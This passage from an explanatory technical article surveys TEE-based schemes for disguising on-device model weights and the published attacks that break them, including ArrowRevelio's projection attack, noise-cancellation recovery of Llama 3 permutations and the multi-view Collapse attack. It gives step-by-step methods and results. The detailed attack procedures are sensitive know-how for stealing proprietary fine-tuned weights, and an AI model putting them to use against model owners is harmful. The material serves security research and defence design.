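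| Model and task | Black-box attacker | ArrowMatch on TransLinkGuard | ArrowMatch on TSQP | ArrowMatch on ShadowNet | No protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, Food101 | 36.3% | 85.6% | 81.8% | 84.6% | 91.5% |
| BERT-Base, QNLI | 70.6% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 90.6% |
| GPT2-Base, MNLI | 42.6% | 81.2% | 73.3% | 81.1% | 81.2% |
| GPT2-XL, SST-2 | 67.0% | 95.0% | 95.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

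The disguise made almost no difference for the language models, except that TSQP lowered the attacker's accuracy on MNLI by about 8 points for GPT2-Base. This is probably because TSQP's training pushes the weights away from the public ones. It can't push them very far without losing the abilities the model gets from the base model. The attack on TSQP still reached 1.64 times the black-box accuracy, averaged over all the tests.

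The disguises worked best on Food101, where ArrowMatch's surrogates were at least 5.9 points less accurate than the private model. Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the surrogate comes within five points, so by their standard ArrowMatch failed there against all five disguises. This would probably not reassure an owner, because the surrogates were still more than twice as accurate as the black-box attacker's.

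The black-box attacker sometimes did no better than guessing, as in Zhou and colleagues' tests. It scored 48.9% for GPT2-Base on SST-2, for example, so the factor of 1.67 partly reflects a weak baseline. The small difference between 1.67 and 1.70 is stronger evidence against the disguises, because it doesn't depend on how well the black-box attacker does.

Designers had often tested their disguises only against the naive attack described earlier, which trains a surrogate directly from the disguised weights. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this attack reached 0.62 to 0.68 times the black-box accuracy.

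ArrowMatch also works on models fine-tuned with LoRA, a popular method that trains only a low-rank change to the weights. In Wang and colleagues' tests on three models, the surrogates averaged between 1.66 and 1.70 times the black-box accuracy, compared with 1.75 times with no protection. This is unsurprising because a low-rank change usually leaves most of the matrix as it was.

### Without a known base model

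ArrowMatch needs the public base model as a reference. Without it, an attacker is in a worse position than someone who holds a complete permuted file. In a complete file, the columns of one matrix must line up with the rows of the next or the network wouldn't work, so sorting the neurons produces a usable model. The matrices exposed on the GPU don't have to line up. With TransLinkGuard's formula, for example, the TEE restores the original order after each layer, so the next matrix keeps its rows in the original order. The attacker can sort the columns of the first matrix but doesn't learn which row of the next matrix each one belongs to. With 768 columns there are about $10^{1884}$ possible matchings, and here such a large number does give some protection.

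The attacker would have to find the connections another way, perhaps by training on the model's answers. Wang and colleagues think lightweight disguises may be good enough for a model its owner trained from scratch, but they didn't test this. Few owners can benefit, because most companies start from a public model to avoid the expense of training a large one from scratch.

Keeping the name of the base model secret is unlikely to help for long. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker identifies the model with existing fingerprinting methods. The attacker could also download every public model with the right matrix sizes and run the first step of ArrowMatch on each. The right model gives distances near zero for almost every column, while the wrong ones should give no close matches.

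Longer training could offer more protection. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their language models for only three passes through the data and ViT-Base for ten. Tang and colleagues compared weights directly and found that CodeLlama-7B's were only moderately similar to Llama 2's after much longer training. Its columns have therefore probably turned much further than 2 degrees. It may still be vulnerable, because ArrowMatch works as long as each column stays closer to its own counterpart than to any other.

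## ArrowCloak: adding a shared vector to hide directions

Wang and colleagues designed ArrowCloak to hide the column directions that ArrowMatch exploits. It adds a multiple of one secret vector to every column of a matrix. In August 2026, other researchers showed how to find this vector and subtract it.

### One secret vector per matrix

Let $w_1, \dots, w_n$ be the columns of the private matrix $W$. ArrowCloak disguises them in three steps:

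1. Combine the columns into one vector $v = k_1w_1 + \dots + k_nw_n$, using secret numbers $k_i$.
2. Replace each column $w_i$ by $p_iw_i + q_iv$, where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are also secret.
3. Put the resulting columns in a secret random order.

If the diagonal matrix $D$ contains the $p_i$, the vector $q$ contains the $q_i$ and $\Pi$ is the permutation, the GPU receives

$$\widetilde W = (WD + vq^\top)\,\Pi.$$

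The added part $vq^\top$ is a mask of rank 1, because all its columns are multiples of $v$.

Suppose the private columns are $w_1 = (1,0,0)$, $w_2 = (0,1,0)$ and $w_3 = (0,0,1)$, and $v = (10,10,10)$, which is ten times their sum. If the $p_i$ are 1, 2 and 1 and the $q_i$ are 1, 3 and −2, the disguised columns, ignoring reordering, are (11, 10, 10), (30, 32, 30) and (−20, −20, −19). All three point almost exactly along $v$ or opposite to it. The first has a cosine distance of 0.39 from $w_1$ and 0.44 from each of the others, so very little can be learned from its direction about which private column it came from.

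The TEE can remove the mask cheaply because it needs only one product with $v$. For an input $X$, the GPU's result for a disguised column is $p_iXw_i + q_iXv$. After restoring the order, the TEE therefore computes

$$Xw_i = \frac{X\tilde w_i - q_i\,Xv}{p_i}.$$

In the example, the input (1, 2, 3) gives $Xv = 60$, and the GPU returns 61, 184 and −117. The TEE subtracts 60, 180 and −120 to get 1, 4 and 3. It then divides these by 1, 2 and 1 to get 1, 2 and 3, the same result the original columns would give.

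For 100 tokens and a 768 × 768 matrix, computing $Xv$ takes about 77,000 multiplications. Multiplying $Xv$ by each $q_i$ takes another 77,000, and so does dividing by the $p_i$. The total of 230,000 is about 0.4% of the GPU's work. ArrowCloak can also protect the product of queries and keys inside attention, where a one-time pad takes too much computation. The TEE adds one random vector to all the queries and another to all the keys, and again needs only matrix-vector products to correct the result.

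### Results against ArrowMatch

Wang and colleagues ran ArrowMatch against ArrowCloak on the same twelve combinations of model and task as before. The surrogates were on average 1.10 times as accurate as a black-box attacker's, compared with 1.65 times for the best earlier disguise. They call this 6.5 times better, comparing how far each ratio is above 1 (0.65 against 0.10). For models fine-tuned with LoRA, the ratio was 1.01.

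In three of the twelve cases, the attacker did worse with the disguised weights than with none. For GPT2-XL, ArrowMatch reached 60.2% and the black-box attacker 67.0%. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that ArrowCloak protects the larger model especially well, but a sensible attacker would ignore the disguised weights there. An attacker who always used the better of the two methods would average about 1.12. The protection was also uneven. For ViT-Base on CIFAR-10, ArrowMatch still reached 68.5%, against 51.9% for the black-box attacker.

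With ArrowCloak, the average cosine distance between a disguised column and its public counterpart was 0.90, almost as large as for unrelated columns. Some columns could still have kept their direction, because a column with $q_i = 0$ gets no mask. The average would also be 0.90 if one column in ten kept its direction and the rest ended up at right angles to their public counterparts.

ArrowCloak was only slightly slower than ShadowNet, taking 6.4 seconds instead of 6.0 for GPT2-XL. On average across the models, restoring the results in the TEE took 41% of ArrowCloak's running time.

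As with DynaMO, ArrowCloak's designers tested it with an attack they had developed against earlier disguises. The tests show that ArrowCloak stops this attack, ArrowMatch, but an attacker who knows how ArrowCloak works can try a different one. Wang and colleagues responded to this concern with an argument from cryptography.

### The claimed link to Learning with Errors

Learning with Errors (LWE) is the problem of solving linear equations whose right-hand sides are slightly wrong. Cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm solves it in general, and the security of several encryption and signature schemes depends on this.

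The secret is a vector $s$ of $n$ whole numbers. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by a fixed number $u$, the modulus. An attacker sees many pairs $(a, b)$, where $a$ is a random vector and

$$b = a \cdot s + e \bmod u$$

for a small random error $e$. With $u = 17$, $s = (3, 5)$ and $a = (4, 7)$, the product is $12 + 35 = 47$, which leaves a remainder of 13. An error of 1 makes $b = 14$.

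Without errors, the attacker could collect $n$ independent equations and solve them by elimination. Errors prevent this because elimination adds and multiplies them until they obscure the answer. The modulus also matters, because if the attacker sees the full numbers instead of remainders, least squares (choosing the answer that minimizes the total squared error) recovers the secret under mild conditions.

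Several secrets can share the same random vectors, which gives the matrix form $B = A^\top S + E \bmod u$. To connect this with ArrowCloak, Wang and colleagues use the fact that $v$ is itself a combination of private columns. The disguised matrix is therefore $\widetilde W = WH$ with $H = (D + kq^\top)\Pi$, where $k$ is the vector of the $k_i$. If $W_{\text{pub}}$ contains the public base model's weights, then

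$$W_{\text{pub}} = \widetilde W H^{-1} + (W_{\text{pub}} - W).$$

This has the same form as LWE. The attacker knows $W_{\text{pub}}$ and $\widetilde W$, which correspond to $B$ and $A^\top$. The secret is $H^{-1}$, and the error is the change made by fine-tuning, apart from its sign. To get integers, Wang and colleagues multiply each matrix by $2^m$ and round. They then check that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation above $2\sqrt n$, about 55 for $n = 768$. They conclude that recovering the private weights is an LWE problem and therefore hard.

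### Three gaps in the argument

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, the August 2026 study that broke ArrowCloak, first examines this argument and finds three gaps.

The most serious problem is that the argument runs in the wrong direction. To show that ArrowCloak is at least as hard to break as LWE is to solve, one has to turn an arbitrary LWE problem into an ArrowCloak problem, so that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues instead rewrite ArrowCloak in the form of LWE. At best, this shows that someone who could solve LWE could break ArrowCloak, and there may be an easier way to break it. An easy problem can be a special case of a hard one. For example, sorting a list of numbers is easy and amounts to finding the shortest route through points on a line, although finding the shortest route through a set of points is hard in general.

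The rounding step also breaks the equation. Multiplying every matrix by $2^m$ scales $W_{\text{pub}}$ and the error by $2^m$, but scales the product of the other two matrices by $2^{2m}$. For example, multiplying each number in $0.75 = 0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.25$ by 4 gives 3 on the left and $2 \cdot 4 + 1 = 9$ on the right. Taking remainders doesn't repair this. A designer could divide the product by $2^m$, but would then have to deal with additional rounding errors. The ArrowCloak paper doesn't include this division.

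Finally, the matrices don't have the distributions that LWE requires. In LWE, $A$ is completely random and the errors are independent of it. In ArrowCloak, both the disguised matrix and the error depend on the private weights, and the secret has the special structure of $H^{-1}$. Looking at the errors alone can't show whether they are independent of everything else.

Even the check on the errors gave mixed results when *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* repeated it on other fine-tuned models. The errors looked bell-shaped in all 73 protected matrices of a BERT model and in 39 of 48 for GPT-2, but in only 1 of 48 for an image classifier and in none of 256 for two image generators. Every matrix passed the standard deviation test, but passing means little because a larger $m$ can make the standard deviation arbitrarily large.

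Chiang and colleagues had independently criticised the LWE argument in a paper posted on 31 July 2026, which introduces their own scheme, MOSAIC. They observe that replacing the fine-tuning changes with fresh random noise would produce noticeably different outputs.

None of this gives an attacker a way to recover the weights. A scheme can be secure even if its proof is wrong. AES, the most widely used cipher, has no proof of this kind, but people trust it because experts have tried to break it for decades. Only its designers had tested ArrowCloak, so without the LWE argument there was little reason to expect it to withstand a new attack.

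### Finding the shared vector and removing it

The new attack, ArrowRevelio, uses the fact that all the masks in a matrix point along the same line. The attacker needs the public base model and one disguised copy of each matrix, but no answers from the private model and no training data. For each matrix, the attack takes four steps:

1. Subtract the average column from every disguised column and compute the singular value decomposition. Its first left singular vector, $\hat u$, is the direction in which the columns vary most, and serves as an estimate of the direction of $v$.
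2. Remove this direction from every public and every disguised column, by replacing each column $w$ with $w - (\hat u \cdot w)\,\hat u$. This is called projection.
3. Compare the directions of the projected columns, and use the Hungarian algorithm to assign each disguised column to a different public one.
4. For each pair, use least squares to find the numbers $p$ and $b$ for which $p\,w_{\text{pub}} + b\,\hat u$ is closest to the disguised column $\tilde w$. The reconstructed private column is $(\tilde w - b\,\hat u)/p$.

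In the example, $v$ points along (1, 1, 1), so projection subtracts each column's mean from its entries. Suppose fine-tuning changed nothing, so the public columns are also $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$.

| Disguised column | Mean of entries | Disguised column after projection | Matching public column after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (11, 10, 10) | 31/3 | (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) | $w_1$: (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) |
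| (30, 32, 30) | 92/3 | (−2/3, 4/3, −2/3) | $w_2$: (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3) |
| (−20, −20, −19) | −59/3 | (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) | $w_3$: (−1/3, −1/3, 2/3) |

Each disguised column again has exactly the same direction as its public counterpart. The second is twice as long because $p_2 = 2$. Fitting it in step 4 gives $p = 2$ and a mask of $(30, 30, 30)$. The original column is then $((30, 32, 30) - (30, 30, 30))/2 = (0, 1, 0)$.

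A real attacker has to estimate the direction of $v$. With only three columns, step 1 gives an estimate that is 1.4 degrees off. This error makes the third disguised column look more like $w_2$ than $w_3$. But the second disguised column resembles $w_2$ even more, and since each public column can be matched only once, the Hungarian algorithm still finds the right order.

The estimate is much better in a real matrix, because hundreds of columns contain the same vector and the mask is far larger than the weights. The ArrowCloak paper describes secret numbers from a range up to a large prime, but the released program draws each $k_i$ from 0 to 4. For 768 nearly perpendicular columns of length 1, $v$ is then about 68 times as long as a column. The $q_i$ typically differ from their average by about 3, so the disguised columns spread roughly 200 units along $v$ and only a few units in other directions.

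Step 4 starts from the disguised column rather than the public one, so it preserves most of what fine-tuning changed. It loses the change along $\hat u$, because the attacker can't separate that part of each column from the mask, and the least-squares fit fills it in with the public column's value. When the mask has rank 1, this affects only one of 768 directions.

### Results on six models

*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* tests the attack on six models disguised with ArrowCloak's released program. The table covers three classifiers and a network that outlines polyps in medical images (Kvasir-SEG). For the classifiers, agreement is the share of test inputs for which the reconstructed and private models give the same answer. For the medical network, agreement measures how closely the two models' outlines match, and performance is the Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct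 outline.

| Model and task | Columns in the right order | Private model's performance | Reconstructed model's performance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, SST-2 | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, Kvasir-SEG | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

All three classifiers came within 1.6 percentage points of the originals, so the attack meets Zhou and colleagues' five-point standard for success. It needs no labelled data, whereas ArrowMatch needs it even against weaker disguises. Reconstructing BERT-Base took 11.5 seconds on a workstation.

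The other two models were versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, fine-tuned with LoRA to draw jewellery and emoji. The attack recovered the order of all their columns. Given the same text and random seed, the reconstructed generators drew pictures similar to those from the private ones, but details such as accessories and backgrounds differed. These results are harder to judge because there is no comparison with pictures from the public model, which might also resemble the private models' pictures.

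The attack also worked when the errors had the bell-shaped distribution that Wang and colleagues wanted. The study tested this on an artificial private model, made by adding random changes with a bell-shaped distribution to the weights of a public image classifier. ArrowRevelio put 99.91% of the model's columns in the right order. So the shared vector would still reveal the column order even if real fine-tuning produced ideal errors.

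ArrowRevelio needs only one version of the disguised weights, so changing the secret numbers regularly, as Wang and colleagues recommend, doesn't stop it. Collapse, a separate attack by Zhou and colleagues, also defeats ArrowCloak, but it combines several versions and uses a small amount of labelled data.

### When the attack works

ArrowRevelio depends on the mask standing out from the weights. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the true and estimated directions of $v$. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* proves that

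$$\sin^2\theta \le \frac{2\delta}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \|v\|^2 \sum_i (q_i - \bar q)^2,$$

where $\bar q$ is the average of the $q_i$. The number $\lambda$ measures how strongly the mask makes the columns vary, and $\delta$ measures the influence of everything else. In the three classifiers, $\delta/\lambda$ was always below 0.0006, which guarantees an error of less than 2 degrees. The actual error was at most 0.032 degrees.

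The ratio $\delta/\lambda$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ if three conditions hold: the $q_i$ vary enough, the columns that make up $v$ don't largely cancel, and the scaled private columns don't get longer on average as $n$ grows. Wider matrices are then easier to attack. The protected matrices in the three classifiers were consistent with these conditions.

A designer could try to violate one of the conditions by making all the $q_i$ equal. Subtracting the average column in step 1 would then cancel the mask, so it would not show in the result. But the average column would point almost exactly along $v$, and an attacker could use that column instead.

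Making the mask smaller doesn't seem to help either. A perpendicular mask as long as the column it hides turns the column by 45 degrees. The masked column's cosine distance from the correct public column is only 0.29, while the next closest public column is typically at 0.80, so ArrowMatch would still work. Raising the distance to 0.80 takes a mask about five times as long as the column. In a matrix with 768 random columns of length 1, masks of that size have a singular value of about 139, whereas the largest singular value of the columns themselves is about 2. ArrowRevelio can therefore easily find a mask large enough to stop ArrowMatch. Trained weights have larger singular values than random ones, but the gap is wide enough to allow for this.

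The attack also needs the right public model and projected columns that are clearly different from one another. With an independently trained GPT-2 model, it placed only 0.09% of the columns correctly, and the reconstructed classifier did little better than guessing, at 51.8%. An attacker can notice such a mistake before reconstructing anything. With the right model, the best match for each disguised column had a cosine similarity on average 0.80 higher than the second-best match, compared with a difference of 0.01 for the wrong model.

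### More than one shared vector

The obvious improvement is to add several shared vectors. With $r$ vectors, each column gets its own combination of them and the mask has rank $r$, so an attacker has to remove $r$ directions instead of one.

The number of vectors in the mask, $r$, is easy to find. The disguised matrix has $r$ large singular values, which come from the mask, followed by a sharp drop. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* tests values of $r$ from 2 to 512 on BERT-Base, and the position of the largest drop gives the correct $r$ for all 72 matrices at every value tested.

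The table shows how well the rest of the attack worked on the sentiment task SST-2. The last column gives the TEE's extra work as a percentage of the work needed to do all the protected multiplications itself.

| Rank of the mask | Columns in the right order | Agreement with the private model | Extra work for the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
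| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

Higher ranks barely affect the recovered column order. Even at rank 512, projection leaves 256 of the 768 directions, which is plenty to tell the columns apart. But the reconstructed weights get worse, because the attacker can't separate the private weights from the mask in the $r$ removed directions. At rank 512, the public model supplies two thirds of each column's directions. An agreement of 48% on SST-2 is no better than guessing, because the task has only two possible answers.

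By then the disguise is also no longer useful. For each token, correcting a matrix with $a$ rows and $b$ columns takes $r(a + b)$ multiplications, compared with $ab$ for the whole product. Across BERT-Base's 72 matrices, the corrections take $r/512$ times as many multiplications as the whole products. At rank 512, the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU. These are operation counts, and running times would depend on the hardware.

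The lower agreement also doesn't prove high-rank masks are safe. ArrowRevelio uses no data, but most attackers could collect at least a few outputs from the private model and train the reconstruction further on them, as ArrowMatch does. At rank 256, such an attacker would start with the right order and about two thirds of the directions nearly correct. That could be a much better starting point than the public model alone, but nobody appears to have tested it.

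In a different setting, low-rank masks do provide some provable protection. Cohen, D'Oliveira and Sprintson (2026), in *Low-Rank Masking for Single-Server Matrix Multiplication*, consider a user who adds fresh random masks of rank $r$ to two matrices and has a server multiply them. The calculations use modular arithmetic, and the user's matrices are completely random. If every entry is 0 or 1 and the rank is 10, the server has less than a 50.05% chance of guessing any given entry, however much computing power it has. They also prove that no low-rank mask can do much better by their measure of secrecy, even when combined with secret invertible transformations such as permutation.

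This guarantee doesn't carry over to ArrowCloak. Remainders wrap around and have no meaningful size, but the disguised weights on the GPU are ordinary numbers, so a large mask stands out. More importantly, an attacker who has the base model already knows roughly what the private weights are. Cohen and colleagues show that an attacker who sees a masked matrix can rule out every candidate that differs from it by a matrix of rank greater than $r$. If only one of the remaining candidates is plausible, the attacker has found the secret.

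Their proof allows for some prior knowledge, but the guarantee weakens quickly as that knowledge grows. They measure it in bits, where 0 bits means the matrices are completely random. For entries of 0 or 1 and masks of rank 10, the general bound on how much the server's guesses can improve reaches 100% at 20 bits, so the bound guarantees nothing beyond that point. Two such matrices with 768 rows and columns contain about 1.2 million bits, and a public base model would reveal far more than 20 of them.

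## Combined transformations and changing keys

A one-time pad hides the TEE's inputs from the GPU, but preparing each new pad takes as much work as the multiplication itself. Designers can save this work by reusing a small set of random vectors. In February 2026, Saini, Jiang and Liu showed in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* that an attacker can exploit this reuse to recover a model's secret permutations, even without a public base model.

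### Reusing ten noise vectors

They attacked a system modelled on TransLinkGuard, which disguises weights by reordering them. Let $W$ be the last weight matrix of a transformer's feed-forward network. The GPU holds $\Pi^{-1}W$, which contains the rows of $W$ in a secret order. The TEE receives the activations $a$ from the GPU, adds a noise vector $m$, reorders the entries and sends back $(a+m)\Pi$. The GPU then computes

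$$(a+m)\Pi \cdot \Pi^{-1}W = aW + mW,$$

and the TEE subtracts $mW$. The noise protects the permutation. Without it, an attacker could compare $a$ with $a\Pi$ and read off the new order.

In the language model Llama 3 8B, $W$ has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns. Computing $mW$ for a fresh $m$ took over 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than two seconds per token for the model's 32 layers. The faster method is to prepare $K$ noise vectors $n_1, \dots, n_K$ and their products $n_iW$ at startup. For each calculation, the TEE draws random coefficients $\alpha_i$ and uses

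$$m = \sum_{i=1}^K \alpha_i n_i, \qquad mW = \sum_{i=1}^K \alpha_i\,(n_iW).$$

With $K = 10$, this takes 0.23 milliseconds per layer. In a test with a 128-token prompt, the model produced its first token after 3.6 seconds instead of 187. $K$ has to stay small because the vectors and their products must fit into the TEE's memory. For this model, a TEE with 128 megabytes has room for at most 56 per layer.

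### Cancelling the noise

Whatever the coefficients are, $m$ is always a combination of the same ten vectors. It therefore lies in a ten-dimensional part of a space with 14,336 dimensions, and an attacker who finds this part can remove it. The attacker controls the GPU and can send the TEE any $a$:

1. Send $a = 0$ slightly more than $K$ times. Each reply is $m\Pi$, pure noise in the secret order.
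2. Use the replies to build a matrix $C$ that turns every such noise vector into zero.
3. Send a vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere. The reply is a 1 in an unknown position, plus noise.
4. Apply $C$. The noise disappears, and the result is equal to one column of $C$. The number of that column is the position to which $\Pi$ moves entry $j$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every $j$.

Suppose there are three entries and $K = 1$, and the replies to $a = 0$ are all multiples of (3, 1, 2). The attacker sends (1, 0, 0) and gets (9, 4, 6). Subtracting 3 · (3, 1, 2) leaves (0, 1, 0), and no other multiple leaves a single 1 among zeros. So $\Pi$ moves the first entry to the second position.

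Before the next layer, the TEE reorders the output with another secret permutation, which the attacker can recover in the same way. This permutation reveals the order of the next layer's attention matrices and its other feed-forward matrices. The attacker can read the first layer's permutation from the reordered token embeddings and work through the whole model from there.

The table gives the time a single-threaded program took to recover one layer's permutation $\Pi$ with $K = 10$.

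| Model | Messages to the TEE | Minutes per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14,346 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,514 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 28,682 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53,258 | 100.7 |

At this rate, the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B would take a little over three hours, not counting the smaller permutations between layers. The reconstructed model scored the same as the original on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. It produced 240 tokens per second without the TEE, compared with 18 with it.

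Saini and colleagues simulated the protocol rather than attacking a product. Their result assumes that TransLinkGuard reuses noise, which they argue is necessary to run large models at a practical speed. The result doesn't apply to a version that uses each pad only once.

### Attempts to repair the noise

The attack always worked once the attacker had $K$ independent noise samples, and never with fewer than $K$. An attacker who doesn't know $K$ can collect replies until new ones stop adding independent directions. Mixing a random subset of the noise vectors each time only meant the attacker needed more messages, and raising $K$ only made the attack take longer.

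A TEE could reject suspicious inputs, such as a long series of zeros. Saini and colleagues did not test this, but they expect it to hinder the attack without removing the weakness. An attacker could probably get around this filter by sending ordinary-looking vectors that differ slightly and comparing the outputs.

Changing the permutation would do little, because the GPU would hold the same rows in a new order and the attacker could match them to the old ones. Changing the noise vectors would help, but only if the TEE used each set of $K$ vectors no more than $K$ times, which would save nothing over $K$ single-use pads. Saini and colleagues also suggest fetching single-use noise from a server, but the model stops working if the device is offline for too long.

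SOTER and TSQP have a similar weakness in how they check the GPU's results. Both mix real inputs with test inputs whose results the TEE already knows, and both build every test from the same few vectors (ten in SOTER). An attacker can record two separate groups of messages and compute which directions occur in both. The real inputs differ between the groups, so the shared directions come from the tests. The attacker can then answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else. The attack worked in a simulation that used random numbers as the real inputs. A model's actual activations may have more in common with each other, which would make the tests harder to isolate.

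### Two kinds of mask

Some designs add a mask to the weights instead of reordering them. NNSplitter uses a sparse mask $S$ to change only about 0.002% of the weights and keeps their original values in the TEE. For a model with 110 million parameters, that is about 2,200 weights. A few well-chosen changes can greatly reduce the model's accuracy, but they leave almost all of the private weights exposed.

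A low-rank mask $L$ can change every weight. In *LoRO* (2025), Xiong, Sun and colleagues build such a mask for each weight matrix from two narrow matrices. They reuse a few of these narrow matrices across all layers, which reduces the memory needed in the TEE from gigabytes to megabytes. They report that a model takes 1.49 times as long to run with LoRO, and 112 times as long when run entirely inside the TEE.

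Xiong and colleagues tested LoRO with an attack they had developed against earlier designs. The attack matches the disguised weights to a public model, estimates scaling factors from the spread of the weights and looks for unusual values. It reached 3.37 times the black-box accuracy on earlier designs but only 0.94 times on LoRO. However, a different attack could still find the mask's directions.

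### One form for every combination

A designer could also combine several of these disguises. This shouldn't normally make the weights easier to steal, because an attacker who has only permuted weights could scale them or add a mask without help. But it may not make them much harder to steal either. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* that any practical combination of sparse masks, low-rank masks, column scalings $D$ and permutations $\Pi$ can be written as

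$$(W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi.$$

The table shows how six existing designs fit this form, and whether they use one key throughout or change it between runs.

| Design | Disguised weights | Key |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | $W + S$ | Fixed |
| LoRO | $W + L$ | Changing |
| TransLinkGuard | $W\Pi$ | Fixed |
| SOTER | $WD$ | Changing |
| TSQP | $WD$ | Fixed |
| ArrowCloak | $(W + L)D\Pi$ | Changing |

To see why, suppose a designer scales the columns, adds a low-rank mask, reorders the columns, scales them again and adds a sparse mask. The result is

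$$(WD_1 + L_1)\,\Pi_1 D_2 + S_1 = WD_1\Pi_1D_2 + L_1\Pi_1D_2 + S_1.$$

The two scalings combine into one. Reordering columns and then scaling them has the same effect as scaling them first, with the factors matched to the original column order, and then reordering them. For example, swapping columns $a$ and $b$ and then multiplying the first by 2 and the second by 3 gives $2b$ and $3a$. Multiplying $a$ by 3 and $b$ by 2 and then swapping them gives the same result. So $\Pi_1D_2 = D_2'\Pi_1$, where $D_2'$ has the factors of $D_2$ in another order, and $D_1D_2'$ is a single scaling $D$.

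The term $L_1\Pi_1D_2$ is still a low-rank mask, because reordering and scaling columns cannot increase the rank. A sparse mask also stays sparse. If the designer adds several masks of the same kind, their sum is a single mask whose rank or number of nonzero entries is at most the total for the originals. The disguised weights are then $WD\Pi_1$ plus one mask of each kind. Factoring out $D\Pi_1$ on the right, which multiplies both masks by its inverse, gives the common form.

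The argument holds for any number of steps, provided the combined masks remain sparse or low-rank enough for the TEE to remove with little computation. An attack on the common form therefore applies to all these combinations. It doesn't apply to GroupCover, which mixes columns, or ShadowNet, which exposes information about its masks to the GPU.

### Lining up several disguised copies

Zhou and colleagues built such an attack, called Collapse. Their TEE keeps the sparse mask but regularly changes the rest of the key, so the attacker records several versions, or views, of the same matrix:

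$$\widetilde W_t = (W + S + L_t)\,D_t\,\Pi_t.$$

The attacker needs at least four views, the public base model, and a small amount of labelled data. The first stage of the attack puts the columns of the views in the same order, using a test based on rank (the number of independent directions in a set of columns).

Suppose we take 32 columns from each of two views, and each view's low-rank mask has rank 2. If both sets come from the same 32 private columns, each private column appears twice with different masks. After correcting for scale, subtracting one copy from the other leaves only mask terms, which together span only 2 + 2 = 4 dimensions. The 64 columns therefore have rank 32 + 4 = 36.

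If one column differs between the sets, 31 private columns appear twice and two appear once. The rank is then 31 + 2 + 4 = 37. Each further difference adds 1. For sets of $k$ columns that differ in $s$ columns, with masks of rank $r$, the rank is

$$k + s + 2r.$$

The rank of 64 columns can't exceed 64, so with $k = 32$ the test can't distinguish four shared columns from fewer. The attacker needs neither the key nor the public model for this test. To allow for rounding error, the attacker counts only directions that contribute more than a small threshold.

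For a matrix with 768 columns, as in BERT-Base, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Choose 80 random columns from each of two views. They share more than four private columns with a probability of about 94%. If they don't, choose again.
2. Replace columns in the second set one at a time, and keep each replacement that lowers the rank. When the rank reaches 84, both sets contain the same private columns.
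3. Remove one column from each set. If the remaining 79 still coincide, the two removed columns belong together. Repeat this until all 80 are paired.
4. Add one unpaired column to each set. If the sets still coincide, the added columns belong together. Continue until all 768 are paired.

### Removing the masks

The second stage removes the low-rank masks. Four columns that appear in two of the views have eight versions, which together span the four private columns and the two views' four mask directions. Another four columns give the same mask directions but four different private ones, so the directions common to both spans are the mask directions.

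The attacker does this for two pairs of views, then finds, for each column, the scaling factor and mask parts that make the column's versions in the two pairs agree. With masks of rank 2, this means solving 768 equations in 9 unknowns. Subtracting the mask part leaves $(W + S)D_0$, where $D_0$ is the scaling of the first view.

In the third stage, the attacker matches columns to those of the public base model by direction, as in ArrowMatch, and rescales each public column to fit its counterpart. Entries changed by the sparse mask then stand out because they differ from the public values much more than fine-tuning would explain. The attacker replaces these entries with public values, adjusts the column lengths and fine-tunes the model on the labelled data.

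Zhou and colleagues tested each stage of the attack on BERT-Base with all four kinds of disguise, averaging three runs. The attack put every column in the right order and recovered the low-rank masks with 99.97% accuracy. It found 99.2% of the entries the sparse mask had changed, and 99.4% of the entries it marked had actually been changed.

### Results on four models

The table compares the surrogates' accuracy with that of a black-box attacker and an attacker who had the private weights. The task was CIFAR-100 image classification for ViT-Base and MNLI, a three-way language-inference task, for the three language models.

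| Model | Black-box attacker | LoRO | TSQP | ArrowCloak | All four kinds combined | Private weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 68.4% | 90.4% | 89.4% | 89.8% | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| BERT-Base | 45.8% | 84.9% | 84.5% | 83.6% | 83.7% | 84.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 66.4% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 83.4% | 83.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.4% | 89.3% | 90.2% | 88.5% | 89.3% | 91.4% |

In all 60 tests, which also covered NNSplitter, TransLinkGuard and two more language tasks, the surrogate's accuracy was within three percentage points of that of the attacker who had the private weights. The average accuracy was 90.0% with all four kinds of disguise combined and between 90.3% and 90.6% with the individual designs. Combining the disguises therefore gave almost no extra protection.

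Zhou and colleagues ran each of these tests only once, and some surrogates did better than the attacker who had the private weights, so differences of about a point mean little. They also tested only each design's method of transforming a weight matrix, not the complete systems. This matters most for TSQP, because its extra training had given one model some protection against ArrowMatch.

### Why changing the key can reveal more

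Designers often change keys to stop an attacker from collecting many observations made with the same key. But if the underlying weights stay the same, each new mask gives the attacker another observation of those weights.

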